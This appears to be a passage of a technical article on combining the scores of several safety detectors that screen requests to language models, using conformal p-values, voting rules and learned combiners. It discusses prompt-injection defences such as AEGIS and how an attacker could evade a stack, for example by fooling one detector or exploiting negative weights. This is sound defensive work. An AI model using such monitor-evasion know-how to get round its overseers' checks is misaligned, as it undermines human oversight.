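1. Rank each detector's scores across the n calibration inputs, from 1 for the lowest to n for the highest.
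2. For each input, keep its largest rank across the detectors.
3. Find the split-conformal threshold for these largest ranks.
4. For each detector, use the score at that rank as its threshold.

Every detector can run at the full α if they all rank inputs identically, but the gain over Bonferroni disappears if the detectors are independent. Timans and colleagues relate the method to corrections by Westfall and Young (1993), which use resampling to estimate how much several tests overlap.

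Ranking and calibrating on the same inputs makes the thresholds slightly too low. With 1,000 calibration inputs, a 1% budget and three detectors whose high scores never coincide, the procedure selects rank 997 for each detector. A new benign input has a 4 in 1,001 chance of exceeding the score at that rank on any one detector, so the stack's FPR averages 12 in 1,001, or 1.2%. With 10,000 inputs, the average falls to 1.02%. The operator can avoid the excess by computing the ranks against a separate set of benign inputs. The formula for the combined score is then fixed before calibration starts, so the split-conformal bound applies exactly.

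This approach works for every counting rule. At least k standardised scores exceed a common threshold exactly when the k-th largest does, so the operator calibrates the threshold on the middle score for a two-of-three vote and on the smallest score for the all-alarm rule. The operator then needs the worst-case bounds only when vendors have set their detectors' thresholds separately.

Under the any-alarm rule, the gain from joint calibration depends on how much the detectors' false alarms overlap, and it can be small. Karne's pair has a joint FPR of 1.8%. If the same proportion of false alarms overlapped at stricter thresholds, joint calibration to 1% would let each detector run at an FPR of about 0.56%, instead of the 0.5% that Bonferroni allows.

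### Two alarms on one robot

*REAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few published counts of overlapping false alarms. Its monitor for robot arms watches for runs in which the robot is about to fail its task. One branch of the monitor scores the risk from the current camera images. The other predicts an internal representation of the images that would follow the robot's proposed actions, and scores the risk from that. The monitor raises an alarm when either branch crosses its own threshold. Both thresholds are set on successful runs, each at a nominal α of 15%.

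In one test with a robot-control model called OpenVLA, 75 of the 150 runs succeeded, so any alarm on those 75 was false. The camera branch raised 14 false alarms and the prediction branch 13.

| Alarm on a successful run | Observed | If independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either branch | 21 (28%) | 24.6 (33%) | 14 to 27 |
| Both branches | 6 (8%) | 2.4 (3%) | 0 to 13 |

The two branches' false alarms overlapped more than independent ones would. With 13 and 14 false alarms among 75 runs, chance would produce six or more shared ones only about once in 80 tests. The counts come from a single training seed, so the exact overlap is uncertain, but some overlap is to be expected because the branches share a visual model.

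The either-branch rate of 28% is nearly double the nominal 15% and close to the union bound of 30%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their α applies to each branch, not to the combined monitor. To hold the whole monitor to 15%, an operator would have to calibrate each branch to 7.5% under Bonferroni. With the overlap seen here, joint calibration would allow about 9.6% for each, again assuming that the proportion stays the same at stricter thresholds.

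With a second control model, π0, the nominal rate was instead too high. It was also 15% per branch, but each branch raised only two false alarms in 90 successful test runs. One of these was shared, so the either-branch rate was 3.3%. The calibration sets contained just 50 successful runs each, and the method used to set the thresholds had no finite-sample guarantee.

On the 75 runs in which OpenVLA failed, the either-branch rule caught 62 failures and the both-branches rule caught 41. The prediction branch alone caught 58, so adding the camera branch under the either-branch rule caught four more failures, but it also raised eight more false alarms. It is hard to call that an improvement without knowing how many failures the prediction branch alone would have caught with its threshold lowered to match the either-branch rule's FPR.

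The same problem affects the published comparison of the two rules. The either-branch rule had higher balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of successful runs left unflagged) in three of four settings, but both rules used the same branch thresholds, and the both-branches rule could have used much looser thresholds within the same budget. The both-branches rule is inherently slower, because it must wait for the slower branch. Averaged over five nominal rates with OpenVLA, the first alarm came 33% of the way through a failed run under the either-branch rule and 53% under the both-branches rule, counting a missed failure as 100%.

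### Voting across the layers of one network

Designers like majority votes because, under the independence formula, the false-alarm rate approaches zero as the number of voters grows. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Beyond Over-Refusal* for AEGIS, a defence against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that a language model later reads. AEGIS measures, at each of several layers, how far the model's activations point in a direction that separates instructions from ordinary information. In one version, called hard voting, each layer votes "attack" if this measurement exceeds a threshold set on benign data, and the system raises an alarm if enough layers agree.

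Suppose L layers vote, each with an FPR of at most β, and an alarm needs Γ votes. A benign input receives at most Lβ votes on average, so a false alarm requires at least Γ − Lβ votes more than average. Hoeffding's inequality says that a sum of L independent yes/no votes exceeds its mean by t or more with a probability of at most exp(−2t²/L). Substituting t = Γ − Lβ gives

$$\text{FPR} \le \exp\!\left(-2L\left(\frac{\Gamma}{L}-\beta\right)^2\right).$$

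If the share of votes Γ/L is fixed at a value above β, this bound falls exponentially as layers are added. Chen and colleagues conclude that the operator can set a loose threshold at each layer to keep recall high and rely on the vote to remove false alarms.

The table shows how much of this depends on independence. It uses a simple majority and β = 10%, the rate in their illustration.

| Layers (votes needed) | Exact, if independent | Hoeffding bound | All layers identical | Worst case |
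|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2) | 2.8% | 14.6% | 10% | 15.0% |
| 5 (3) | 0.9% | 8.2% | 10% | 16.7% |
| 7 (4) | 0.3% | 4.5% | 10% | 17.5% |

Adding layers removes nearly all false alarms if the layers are independent, and changes nothing if they always give the same result. In the worst case, it raises the stack's false-positive rate.

Chen and colleagues assume that non-adjacent layers err approximately independently, and they concede that the bound is optimistic if this is false. The assumption seems likely to fail because each layer builds on the output of the layer below, and all the layers process the same text. A harmless installation guide full of commands will probably resemble an injected instruction in many layers at once. The default version of AEGIS also takes its votes from a window of three layers starting halfway through the network, and if those layers are adjacent, the assumption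 doesn't cover them.

Partial overlap in the layers' errors is enough to stop the exponential decline. Suppose 5% of benign inputs set off every layer, and on the rest the layers err independently at a rate that brings each one's total FPR to 10%. Going from three layers to seven lowers the majority vote's FPR from 5.8% to 5.0%, and adding more layers can't bring it below 5%, because voting can't remove errors that every layer shares.

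The published measurements don't show how much the layers of AEGIS overlap. Chen and colleagues varied the number of layers from three to seven on two Llama models, with three starting positions each. The FPR fell in two of the six series and rose in the other four, for example from 1.2% to 2.0%. These rises are weak evidence against the exponential claim, because AEGIS by default adds standardised scores instead of counting votes, and its threshold targets a 5% FPR on benign data. If each variant had its own threshold, any benefit from extra layers would appear mainly as higher recall. A fair test would fix β at each layer, count the votes on benign inputs and compare the result with the binomial formula.

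For the main experiment, on Qwen3-4B, the text gives an FPR of 0.29%, but the results table lists 0.0290, which is 2.9%. The accuracy figures in the same table agree with 2.9%. That rate is below the 5% target and does not depend on Hoeffding's inequality, because the operator can use benign data to set a threshold on the summed score, however much the layers overlap. Hard voting does not need the inequality either if the operator calibrates the k-th largest standardised layer score. An operator who instead loosened every layer to a 10% FPR and relied on the exponential bound could get a stack FPR above 10%.

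### Matching the rule to the errors

The any-alarm rule suits detectors that miss different attacks. Suppose a guard model and a probe each catch 60% of attacks at an FPR of 0.5%. Flagging every input that either one flags keeps the combined FPR at or below 1%. Combined recall is 84% if their misses are independent, and could reach 100% if each catches what the other misses. If both catch the same 60%, the second detector adds nothing to recall and may add up to 0.5 percentage points to the FPR.

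The all-alarm rule suits detectors that catch the same attacks but raise different false alarms. Suppose two detectors each catch 95% of attacks at a loose threshold with an FPR of 10%, and their false alarms are independent. Requiring both to raise an alarm gives an FPR of 1%. The combination misses an attack if either detector misses it, so by the union bound it misses at most 5% + 5% = 10% of attacks, and recall is at least 90%. This only works if the operator loosens the individual thresholds, because otherwise most of the allowed FPR goes unused.

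The all-alarm rule is riskier against attackers than its recall on a fixed test set suggests, because an attacker needs to fool only one detector to get a request through. Under the any-alarm rule, the attacker must fool all of them. The any-alarm rule with joint calibration is therefore usually the better starting point when attackers adapt their prompts.

A two-of-three vote makes sense mainly when the operator worries that a detector might fail. If an update makes one detector flag everything, the any-alarm rule blocks all traffic, while the vote flags whatever either of the other two flags. That is at most 2% of benign inputs if each of those two has a 1% false-positive rate. If one detector stops raising alarms, the all-alarm rule never raises one either, but the vote still flags any input that both remaining detectors flag.

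## Combining p-values from several detectors

Counting rules reduce each detector's output to a yes or a no, so a request that narrowly misses all three thresholds raises no alarm, even if benign requests almost never come that close on all three. Conformal p-values keep more information because they measure how unusual each score is on a scale shared by all detectors.

### One scale for every detector

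For a detector that gives an input x the score s(x), and n benign calibration inputs, the conformal p-value is

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i : s(x_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

The count in the numerator is the number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one. Suppose the guard model gives a request a score of 0.97, and 19 of 999 calibration inputs score at least that high. The p-value is (19 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.02. The probe gives the same request a score of 6.2 on its own scale, and 29 of the calibration inputs score at least that high, so the p-value is 0.03. The request's score is slightly more unusual on the guard model than on the probe.

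For every t between 0 and 1, a benign request's p-value is at most t with probability at most t. This follows from the same ranking argument as the split-conformal bound and, like that bound, holds on average over calibration sets.

A rule filter that outputs only "yes" or "no" can produce only two p-values. If it flags two of the 999 calibration inputs, a "yes" has a p-value of 3/1,000 and a "no" has a p-value of 1.

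### Six rules for one request

Suppose a second guard model replaces the rule filter and gives the request a p-value of 0.20. The operator now has 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, and needs a single p-value to compare with the false-positive budget. The standard rules for combining them give very different results.

| Rule | Combined p-value | Alarm at α = 5%? | Dependence between detectors it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
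| Bonferroni | 0.060 | no | any |
| Simes | 0.045 | yes | none, or many positive kinds |
| Fisher | 0.006 | yes | none |
| Twice the mean | 0.167 | no | any |
| Cauchy | 0.034 | yes | mild kinds, approximately, at small α |
| Average of e-values | 0.40 | no | any |

Bonferroni multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of detectors, which amounts to splitting the false-positive budget equally among them. Simes (1986) also uses the other p-values. With three detectors, his rule multiplies the smallest by 3, the second smallest by 3/2 and the largest by 1, and takes the lowest result. He assumed the p-values were independent. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, cite later proofs that the rule is valid for a large class of dependence structures, but doubt that even those assumptions hold in practice.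 Hommel (1983) made the rule valid under any dependence by multiplying the result by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83. That raises 0.045 to 0.083, which no longer triggers an alarm.

Fisher's method multiplies the p-values together. If t is the product of m independent p-values, the combined p-value is

$$t\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{(-\log t)^i}{i!}.$$

For this request t is 0.00012 and the sum is about 50.8, which gives 0.006.

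The average of several valid p-values is not always a valid p-value. Suppose two detectors each give valid p-values. On 2% of benign requests their p-values always add up to 0.02, so that one is 0.005 when the other is 0.015, and on all other benign requests they are equal. The average is then 0.01 or less on 2% of benign requests, but a valid p-value can be that low on at most 1%. Vovk and Wang, in *Combining p-values via averaging*, credit Rüschendorf and, independently, Meng with the result that doubling the average always gives a valid p-value and that no smaller factor works in general.

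Twice the mean behaves much like the all-alarm rule. With three detectors and α = 5%, the p-values must add up to at most 0.075 to raise an alarm, so a single p-value above 0.075 prevents one, whatever the other two are. *Testing with p\*-values* (2020) describes a less strict version that compares the mean with a random threshold between 0 and 2α. This threshold is higher than the usual α/2 three times out of four. The example request, with a mean of 0.083, would raise an alarm one time in six, so a user could get a different result by sending the same text again.

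Operators can use a sharper rule when the p-values are exchangeable, as they might be if one guard model is run three times with different random seeds. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives the combined p-value as twice the smallest running average. If the three runs gave 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20 in that order, the running averages would be 0.02, 0.025 and 0.083, and the combined p-value would be 0.04. The operator has to fix the order in advance. P-values from different detectors are rarely exchangeable, so this rule doesn't suit combinations of different detectors.

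Liu and Xie (2020) proposed the Cauchy combination, which converts each p-value to 1/tan(πp), averages the results and converts the average back. In the example, the converted values are 15.9, 10.6 and 1.4, and their average of 9.3 gives a combined p-value of 0.034. On benign inputs, the converted values follow the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that the average of several independent values has the same distribution as a single value. If the detectors are dependent, the method is valid only as α approaches 0 and under mild assumptions.

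Under the Cauchy rule, a p-value of 0.99 becomes −31.8, which cancels two p-values of 0.02. This is a weakness for safety detectors because an attacker can hide a request from the whole stack by making it look exceptionally harmless to one detector. When a rule filter doesn't flag a request, its p-value of 1 becomes minus infinity and prevents an alarm. Twice the mean has the same problem with a rule filter, since a single p-value of 1 keeps the combined value above 0.66.

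The last row of the table uses e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average over benign inputs is at most 1, and large values are suspicious. At most 5% of benign inputs can have an e-value of 20 or more, because otherwise the average would exceed 1. So an operator with a false-positive budget of α can raise an alarm when the e-value reaches 1/α. The mean of several detectors' e-values is also an e-value, because its average over benign inputs is at most 1 no matter how the detectors depend on one another. Vovk and Wang develop this theory in *E-values: Calibration, combination, and applications*.

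Converting p-values into e-values loses a lot of evidence. One valid conversion is 1/(2√p), which gives 3.5, 2.9 and 1.1 for the example. Their mean is 2.5, far below the 20 needed for a 5% budget. If scores are never negative, the operator can skip p-values and compute an e-value by dividing the new score by the average of all n + 1 scores. Under exchangeability, this ratio averages exactly 1. If the guard model's 999 calibration scores average 0.02, a score of 0.97 has an e-value of about 46, enough for an alarm on its own. But if the other two detectors have e-values of 1, the mean is 16, which is too low for an alarm.

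### Three copies of one detector

Fisher's method gives the smallest combined p-value in the example because it treats the three p-values as independent evidence. Suppose the operator has unknowingly deployed the same detector three times. At a nominal 1% false-positive rate, Fisher's method raises an alarm when the geometric mean of the three p-values is at most 0.061. Because the three p-values are identical, their geometric mean equals the single detector's p-value, so the stack flags about 6% of benign inputs.

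The relative error is larger at smaller budgets. At a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1%, three copies flag about 2.4% of benign inputs. For the service with a million benign requests a day, that means about 24,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

The next table gives the actual FPR of five rules at a nominal 1%, assuming each detector's p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on benign inputs. The last column shows the highest FPR that any pattern of dependence among the detectors can produce.

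| Rule | Independent | Three copies | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 1.0% | 0.33% | 1% |
| Simes | 1% | 1% | 1.8% |
| Fisher | 1% | 6.1% | 15% |
| Twice the mean | below 0.0001% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Cauchy | 1% | 1% | about 2.7% |

The Simes and Cauchy rules give a false-positive rate of exactly 1% both for independent detectors and for identical ones. Chen, Liu and colleagues prove that they are the only rules with this property in two broad classes that cover most methods in common use. Neither rule exceeds 1% by much in the worst case. An operator who must use a textbook formula and suspects some overlap between detectors would do better with Simes than with Fisher. Simes also avoids the Cauchy rule's weakness with large p-values.

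Karne found that two detectors share few false alarms at a 1% threshold, but that isn't enough to justify Fisher's method. The method also uses moderate p-values such as 0.1 or 0.2, and detectors can give similar p-values to mildly odd requests even when their most extreme false alarms differ.

It's easy to wrongly assume that p-values are independent. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for detecting unusual stretches of time-series data, such as a video clip of a car skidding. The method applies several randomly chosen changes to each clip, such as reversing or shuffling its frames, and measures how badly a model predicts each change. Each change yields a conformal p-value, and Fisher's method combines them. The bound on false detections requires independent p-values, but choosing the changes independently doesn't by itself guarantee this, because the p-values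 all come from the same clip. A normal but odd clip may well get several small p-values at once.

### Dependence between requests

The dependence discussed so far arises because several detectors examine the same request. P-values for different requests are also dependent if they use the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain too few high scores, every new benign request gets a p-value that is too small.

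For two benign requests, Bates and colleagues show that this correlation is exactly 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of calibration inputs, or about 0.1% with 1,000 inputs. The correlation matters when the operator pools thousands of requests to test whether any is an attack, but not when the operator judges one request at a time. With three times as many pooled requests as calibration inputs, Fisher's method at a nominal 5% raises a false alarm about 20.5% of the time. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%. Both rates are limits for large samples.

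The same authors prove that sharing a calibration set creates only a kind of positive dependence under which Simes's rule remains valid. Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2026), in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, therefore argue that rules designed for any dependence are needlessly conservative when pooling requests. They rely on a result in Vovk, Wang and Wang (2020), *Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, that Simes's rule dominates all such rules.

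An operator can't use this proof to justify applying Simes's rule to several detectors on one request. The proof requires the benign inputs to be independent, but the detectors all read the same text. Their p-values can even be negatively dependent. For example, if one detector tends to flag long harmless prompts and another tends to flag short ones, a small p-value from the first makes a small one from the second less likely.

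### From image classifiers to language models

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) makes this distinction explicitly and sets out an approach that later work applies to language models. It uses up to 11 scores from one neural network classifier to detect images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Most of the scores measure how far a layer's activations depart from their usual values or correlations, and one comes from the classifier's final output.

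With K scores, the procedure has three steps:

1. Compute a conformal p-value for each score.
2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Raise an alarm if, for any i from 1 to K, the i-th smallest p-value is at most

$$\frac{i\,\alpha}{K\,(1+\epsilon)\,(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1K)}.$$

Without the last two factors in the denominator, this is Simes's rule. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K is Hommel's correction for arbitrary dependence. The factor 1 + ε leaves a margin for an unlucky calibration set.

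With this margin, the bound holds with high confidence instead of on average, if the calibration set is large enough. The required size depends on α, δ, ε and K, but not on the detectors or the data. Three detectors with α = 1%, δ = 5% and ε = 1 require about 11,000 benign inputs. By comparison, the umbrella algorithm requires at least 299 for the same confidence when the operator calibrates one combined score.

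Magesh and colleagues measured recall at an FPR of 10%. For a ResNet34 classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 image collection, recall on four collections of unfamiliar images ranged from 73% to 81% with the final-output score alone, from 83% to 91% with one of the layer measures, and from 92% to 96% with the other. Combining all 11 scores gave 97% to 98% on all four. Raising an alarm when at least half of the scores crossed their thresholds gave only 81% to 91%.

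Most of the gain came from combining the scores rather than from using Simes's thresholds instead of Bonferroni's. The rule with Simes's thresholds was never worse than Bonferroni's, but its largest advantage was about 3.5 percentage points. Adding more scores didn't always help. With a DenseNet classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and house-number photographs as the unfamiliar images, one layer measure alone had a recall of 78%, compared with 71% for the full combination. A score that can't distinguish the unfamiliar images makes every threshold stricter without improving detection.

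In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) used the method to detect false answers from language models. They sampled 20 answers to each question and computed four scores, each measuring how much the answers disagree in wording or meaning. The calibration set held 1,000 questions that the model nearly always answered correctly. At an FPR of 10%, the combination had the highest recall for three of four models on TriviaQA, but it beat the best single score by at most 1.4 percentage points. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, it was never the best and trailed by up to 4.4 points.

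The combination is more useful as protection against choosing the wrong score. With DeepSeek-v2-Lite, the score that compares wording had the highest recall on CoQA, at 73%, but only 45% on TriviaQA. The combination had 68% on CoQA and 91% on TriviaQA. An operator who chose the wording score based on CoQA would have missed more than half of the false answers on TriviaQA.

These results don't test the theoretical guarantee. Li and colleagues chose the constant in the threshold empirically to reach a 10% FPR, and they acknowledge that 1,000 calibration questions were too few for the theorem, which would need about 2,000 with four scores, δ = 5% and ε = 1. Calibrating on 3,000 questions drawn from both data sets raised recall modestly in most cases. But if an operator's traffic resembles only one of the data sets, calibrating on the mixture breaks exchangeability, and the p-values lose their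 guarantee.

The right way to combine p-values also depends on the hypothesis being tested. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) test whether attack prompts come from a new attack method or a known one. They compute a conformal p-value against each known method, using the target model's internal representations, and accumulate the evidence over recent prompts. A prompt from one known method has a tiny p-value against the others, so Bonferroni would raise an alarm on familiar attacks. They therefore require strong evidence against every known method.

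For a single prompt, this means raising an alarm when the largest p-value is at most α. No correction for the number of methods is needed, because if the prompt comes from a known method, its p-value against that method is valid, and the largest p-value can't be smaller than that one.

The same argument gives a false-positive bound within each group of benign traffic. An operator could calibrate the stack's combined score separately on coding prompts, short security questions and long security conversations, and flag a request only if its p-value is at most α against all three. The FPR within each group is then at most α on average over calibration sets, and the operator doesn't need to know which group a request belongs to. This lowers recall, because the stack misses an attack if its score would be normal in any one group.

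### Small calibration sets

With n benign calibration inputs, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the new input scores above every calibration input. With 99 calibration inputs, for example, no p-value can be below 0.01. Rules that correct for several detectors need much smaller p-values. The table shows how many calibration inputs each rule needs before one detector alone can raise an alarm with a 1% false-positive budget.

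| Rule | 3 detectors | 11 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 299 | 1,099 |
| Hommel | 549 | 3,321 |
| Magesh and colleagues, with ε = 1 | 1,099 | 6,643 |

A budget of 0.1% makes each of these numbers about ten times larger. With fewer inputs, an attack that only one detector recognises gets through, even if its score is far above anything in benign traffic.

Slightly larger sets still waste some of the budget, because conformal p-values move in steps of 1/(n + 1). With 598 inputs and three detectors, Bonferroni requires a p-value of at most 0.33%. The two smallest possible values are 0.17% and 0.334%, so only the smallest qualifies, and the stack's average FPR can't exceed 0.5%.

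Requiring high confidence makes the shortage worse. Bates and colleagues also show how to raise conformal p-values so that they are valid for the operator's own calibration set with probability 1 − δ. With 1,000 inputs and δ = 10%, the smallest p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.0046. A Bonferroni correction for three detectors then brings it to about 0.014, so no single detector can raise an alarm at the 1% level.

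Fisher's method can produce a smaller p-value than any single detector can, but only by assuming that the detectors are independent. With 99 benign inputs, the smallest possible p-value for each detector is 0.01, and Fisher's method combines three of these into about 0.0001. Ninety-nine inputs are too few to show how often all three detectors reach their extremes together, so the combined figure depends entirely on that assumption.

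### Calibrating the combined value

An operator who can run all the detectors on the same benign inputs doesn't need to assume anything about how the detectors depend on each other. As with ranks, the operator can compute the p-values against one benign set and calibrate the combined value on another. Even Fisher's method on three copies of one detector then keeps the false-positive rate within a 1% budget. Hommel's correction and the factor 1 + ε no longer affect which inputs are flagged, because multiplying every combined value by the same constant doesn't change their order.

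If each vendor returns a p-value based on its own private calibration data, nobody has joint scores, and Bonferroni is the sensible default. Hommel's rule gives a smaller combined p-value than Bonferroni only when several detectors have small p-values, and with twice the mean, a large p-value from any one vendor can block an alarm.

Once the operator has calibrated the threshold, the choice of formula affects only recall. Suppose three independent detectors each give an attack a p-value of 0.10. Fisher's method combines these into 0.032, and Simes's rule gives 0.10. If one detector instead gives 0.004 and the others give 0.6 and 0.7, Fisher's method gives 0.047 and Simes's rule gives 0.012. Magnani and colleagues describe the same trade-off for pooled inputs, with Simes's rule better for rare, strong signals and Fisher's method better for many weak ones. Fisher's method therefore suits attacks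 that produce a weak signal on every detector, and Simes's rule suits a stack whose detectors specialise in different attacks.

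## Learning the combination: the three-stage procedure

Calibrating the threshold last keeps the false-positive rate within its bound under any formula, so the operator can choose the formula for recall alone. An operator who has examples of attacks can fit the formula to them instead of guessing whether Fisher's or Simes's rule will suit future attacks.

### The best combiner for a given budget

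Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 what the best formula is. Let s be the list of scores that the detectors give one input, f₀(s) the probability (or density) of that list among benign inputs, and f₁(s) the same among harmful inputs. The likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda(s) = \frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}.$$

Suppose we raise an alarm when Λ exceeds a threshold, and choose the threshold so that the FPR is exactly α. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no other rule with an FPR of at most α has higher recall.

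Suppose a guard model and a probe each output yes or no. This table gives an invented share for each of the four possible patterns.

| Pattern | Share of benign inputs | Share of harmful inputs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 0.2% | 50% | 250 |
| Only the probe flags | 0.3% | 25% | 83 |
| Only the guard model flags | 0.8% | 10% | 12.5 |
| Neither flags | 98.7% | 15% | 0.15 |

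The operator adds patterns from the top until the false-positive budget runs out, so the best rule for the same two detectors depends on the budget. With a budget of 0.2%, the best rule is the all-alarm rule, which has a recall of 50%. With 0.5%, it is to follow the probe and ignore the guard model, which raises recall to 75%. With 1.3%, it is the any-alarm rule, which has a recall of 85%.

The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule, with threshold c, to any other rule with the same or a lower FPR. The inputs that only the likelihood-ratio rule flags all have a ratio above c, so their share of harmful traffic is at least c times their share of benign traffic. For the inputs that only the other rule flags, the harmful share is at most c times the benign share. Since the other rule's FPR is no higher, the inputs that only it flags make up no more of the benign traffic than those that only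 the likelihood-ratio rule flags. They therefore make up no more of the harmful traffic either.

The lemma assumes that the operator knows f₀ and f₁, but in practice no operator does. Counting patterns works for two yes/no verdicts but not for continuous scores. Three detectors with ten score ranges each have 1,000 patterns, and a benign data set of ordinary size would contain no examples of most of the suspicious ones. f₁ also depends on the mix of attacks, so a combiner that is best for one mix may be poor for another.

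### Fitting the ratio

Logistic regression is the simplest way to approximate the ratio. It models the probability that an input is harmful as

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1s_1+\dots+w_ms_m)}}$$

and chooses the weights that make the labels of the training examples most likely. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is harmful equal Λ(s) times the ratio of harmful to benign examples in the training data. A threshold on the fitted probability is therefore a threshold on the estimated Λ. The training set can be half harmful even if live traffic is a thousand to one benign, because the mix mainly changes the constant b, and the final threshold absorbs that.

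If the detectors are independent within each class, log Λ is a sum of one term per detector. Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values, is then ideal if the p-values of harmful inputs have a density proportional to p⁻ᵃ, with the same a for every detector. In that case each term is −a log p plus a constant, so the sum ranks inputs in the same order as Fisher's method. If a differs between detectors, a logistic regression on the −log p values estimates a separate weight for each.

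When detectors are correlated, the best combination can give a negative weight to a detector that is informative on its own. Suppose two guard models have normally distributed scores with the same spread in both classes and a correlation of 0.5. Harmful inputs score three standard deviations higher than benign ones on the first model and one higher on the second. The best weights are then in the ratio 2.5 to −0.5. The second model's score mostly measures how alarming a text looks, so subtracting some of it corrects the first model's tendency to score alarming-looking texts too high.

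A negative weight is dangerous in a safety stack because an attacker can lower the combined score by making a request look worse to the second guard model. In this example, forbidding negative weights only reduces recall at a 1% FPR from 77% to 75%.

Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, can learn that two moderate scores together are more suspicious than either alone. They need more data than logistic regression, and they give the same score to all inputs that fall in the same regions, which may cause ties near the threshold. Both methods fit the whole data set by default, while the operator cares about the top 1% or 0.1% of benign scores. A model can separate typical attacks from typical benign requests well and still rank that small group badly.

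### The procedure step by step

A usable combiner needs work before and after the fit. The whole procedure has three stages:

1. Put the scores on a common scale. For each detector, compute the median and the spread of its scores on benign development data. Subtract the median from every new score and divide by the spread.
2. Merge the scaled scores into one number S, using weights that are either fixed in advance or fitted to labelled examples. Then freeze the detectors, the scales and the weights.
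3. Set one threshold on S with the split-conformal rule or the umbrella algorithm, using benign inputs that played no part in the first two stages. Raise an alarm when S is above it.

The first stage matters most when the weights are fixed, since a plain logistic regression can correct for a bad choice of units. Ranks are an alternative to medians and spreads, but they discard information about extreme scores. With 1,000 development inputs, every score above the highest benign score gets the same rank, however far above it is. Dividing by the spread can fail for guard models, because if nearly all benign scores are close to 0, the spread is also close to 0 and the scaled scores become very large. Setting a minimum spread prevents this.

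In the second stage, the combiner has to learn from detector scores on inputs that the detectors weren't trained on. For example, a guard model trained on 5,000 harmful prompts might give nearly all of them a score of 0.99. A combiner fitted to those scores would give the probe almost no weight because the guard model would appear never to miss, even though it might miss one in five new attacks.

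Out-of-fold scores fix this. The operator divides the training data into five parts, trains the guard model on four, scores the fifth, and repeats this with each part held out in turn, so that every example has a score from a model that never trained on it. The combiner learns from these scores, and the operator then trains the final guard model on all five parts. The final model's scores will differ slightly from the out-of-fold ones, which is one more reason to set the threshold afterwards, on the finished stack. For a vendor's detector with unknown training data, the best substitute is to fit the combiner on recent examples that the vendor is unlikely to have trained on.

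### What bad weights can damage

The false-positive guarantee comes entirely from the third stage. By then S is a fixed formula, so the ranking argument for a single score applies unchanged. That argument doesn't depend on the harmful examples, so the bound still holds if they are mislabelled, out of date or planted by an attacker.

Recall is not protected in this way. The next table assumes two independent detectors with normally distributed scores. Harmful inputs score on average 2.5 standard deviations higher than benign ones on the guard model and 1.5 higher on the probe. The threshold gives an FPR of 1% in every row.

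| Weights (guard model, probe) | Recall |
|---|---|
| 2.5, 1.5 (best) | 72% |
| 1, 1 | 69% |
| 1.5, 2.5 (swapped) | 60% |
| 1, 0 (guard model alone) | 57% |
| 0, 1 (probe alone) | 20% |
| −1, 1 (wrong sign) | 0.1% |

Equal weights lose only three points, and even swapped weights do slightly better than the guard model alone. With the wrong sign, the stack catches a smaller share of attacks than random flagging would. An operator who watches only the false-alarm rate would not notice.

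### Other procedures with three stages

The phrase "three-stage" has no fixed meaning in this field. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an intrusion detector that builds a graph of processes, files and network connections from system logs, then scores each node for unusual attributes, unusual structure and implausible interactions. It fuses the scores and takes a vote in the third stage. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) divides a company's security pipeline into detectors, fusion of their signals, and triage by a language model, so fusion is the second stage.

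Yang and colleagues also give a good reason to merge scores instead of requiring detectors to agree. They plotted malicious nodes' scores from two earlier intrusion detectors, one that examines nodes and one that examines interactions. No node scored high on both, so requiring both to raise an alarm at those thresholds would have caught nothing. On six data sets from a US defence research programme, their system found 24.8 malicious nodes on average with 6.2 false positives, while the runner-up found 7.2 with 136.5. However, these are counts on the test data, and the systems did not run at the same FPR.

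The closest published match to the procedure above is a method for detecting AI-generated images. *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Mu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses three measurements: the distance between an image's features and those of its nearest authentic photographs, how much the features move when a little noise is added to the image, and how badly a model trained on authentic photographs reconstructs the fine traces that cameras leave. It scales each measurement by its median and interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) on authentic development images, with a minimum spread. The first two measurements together get half the weight in the final score, and the third gets the other half.

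The third stage applies the split-conformal rule with a 5% budget and 5,000 independent authentic images, which sets the threshold at the 4,751st smallest score. A set of that size would nearly always give a true FPR between 4.4% and 5.6% on photographs from the same source. Mu and colleagues state that this depends on exchangeability, and they evaluate the FPR for each image source separately. Their added modules train only on authentic images, so fixed weights are the natural choice. The method still ranked generated images above authentic ones 96.6% of the time, averaged over six benchmarks.

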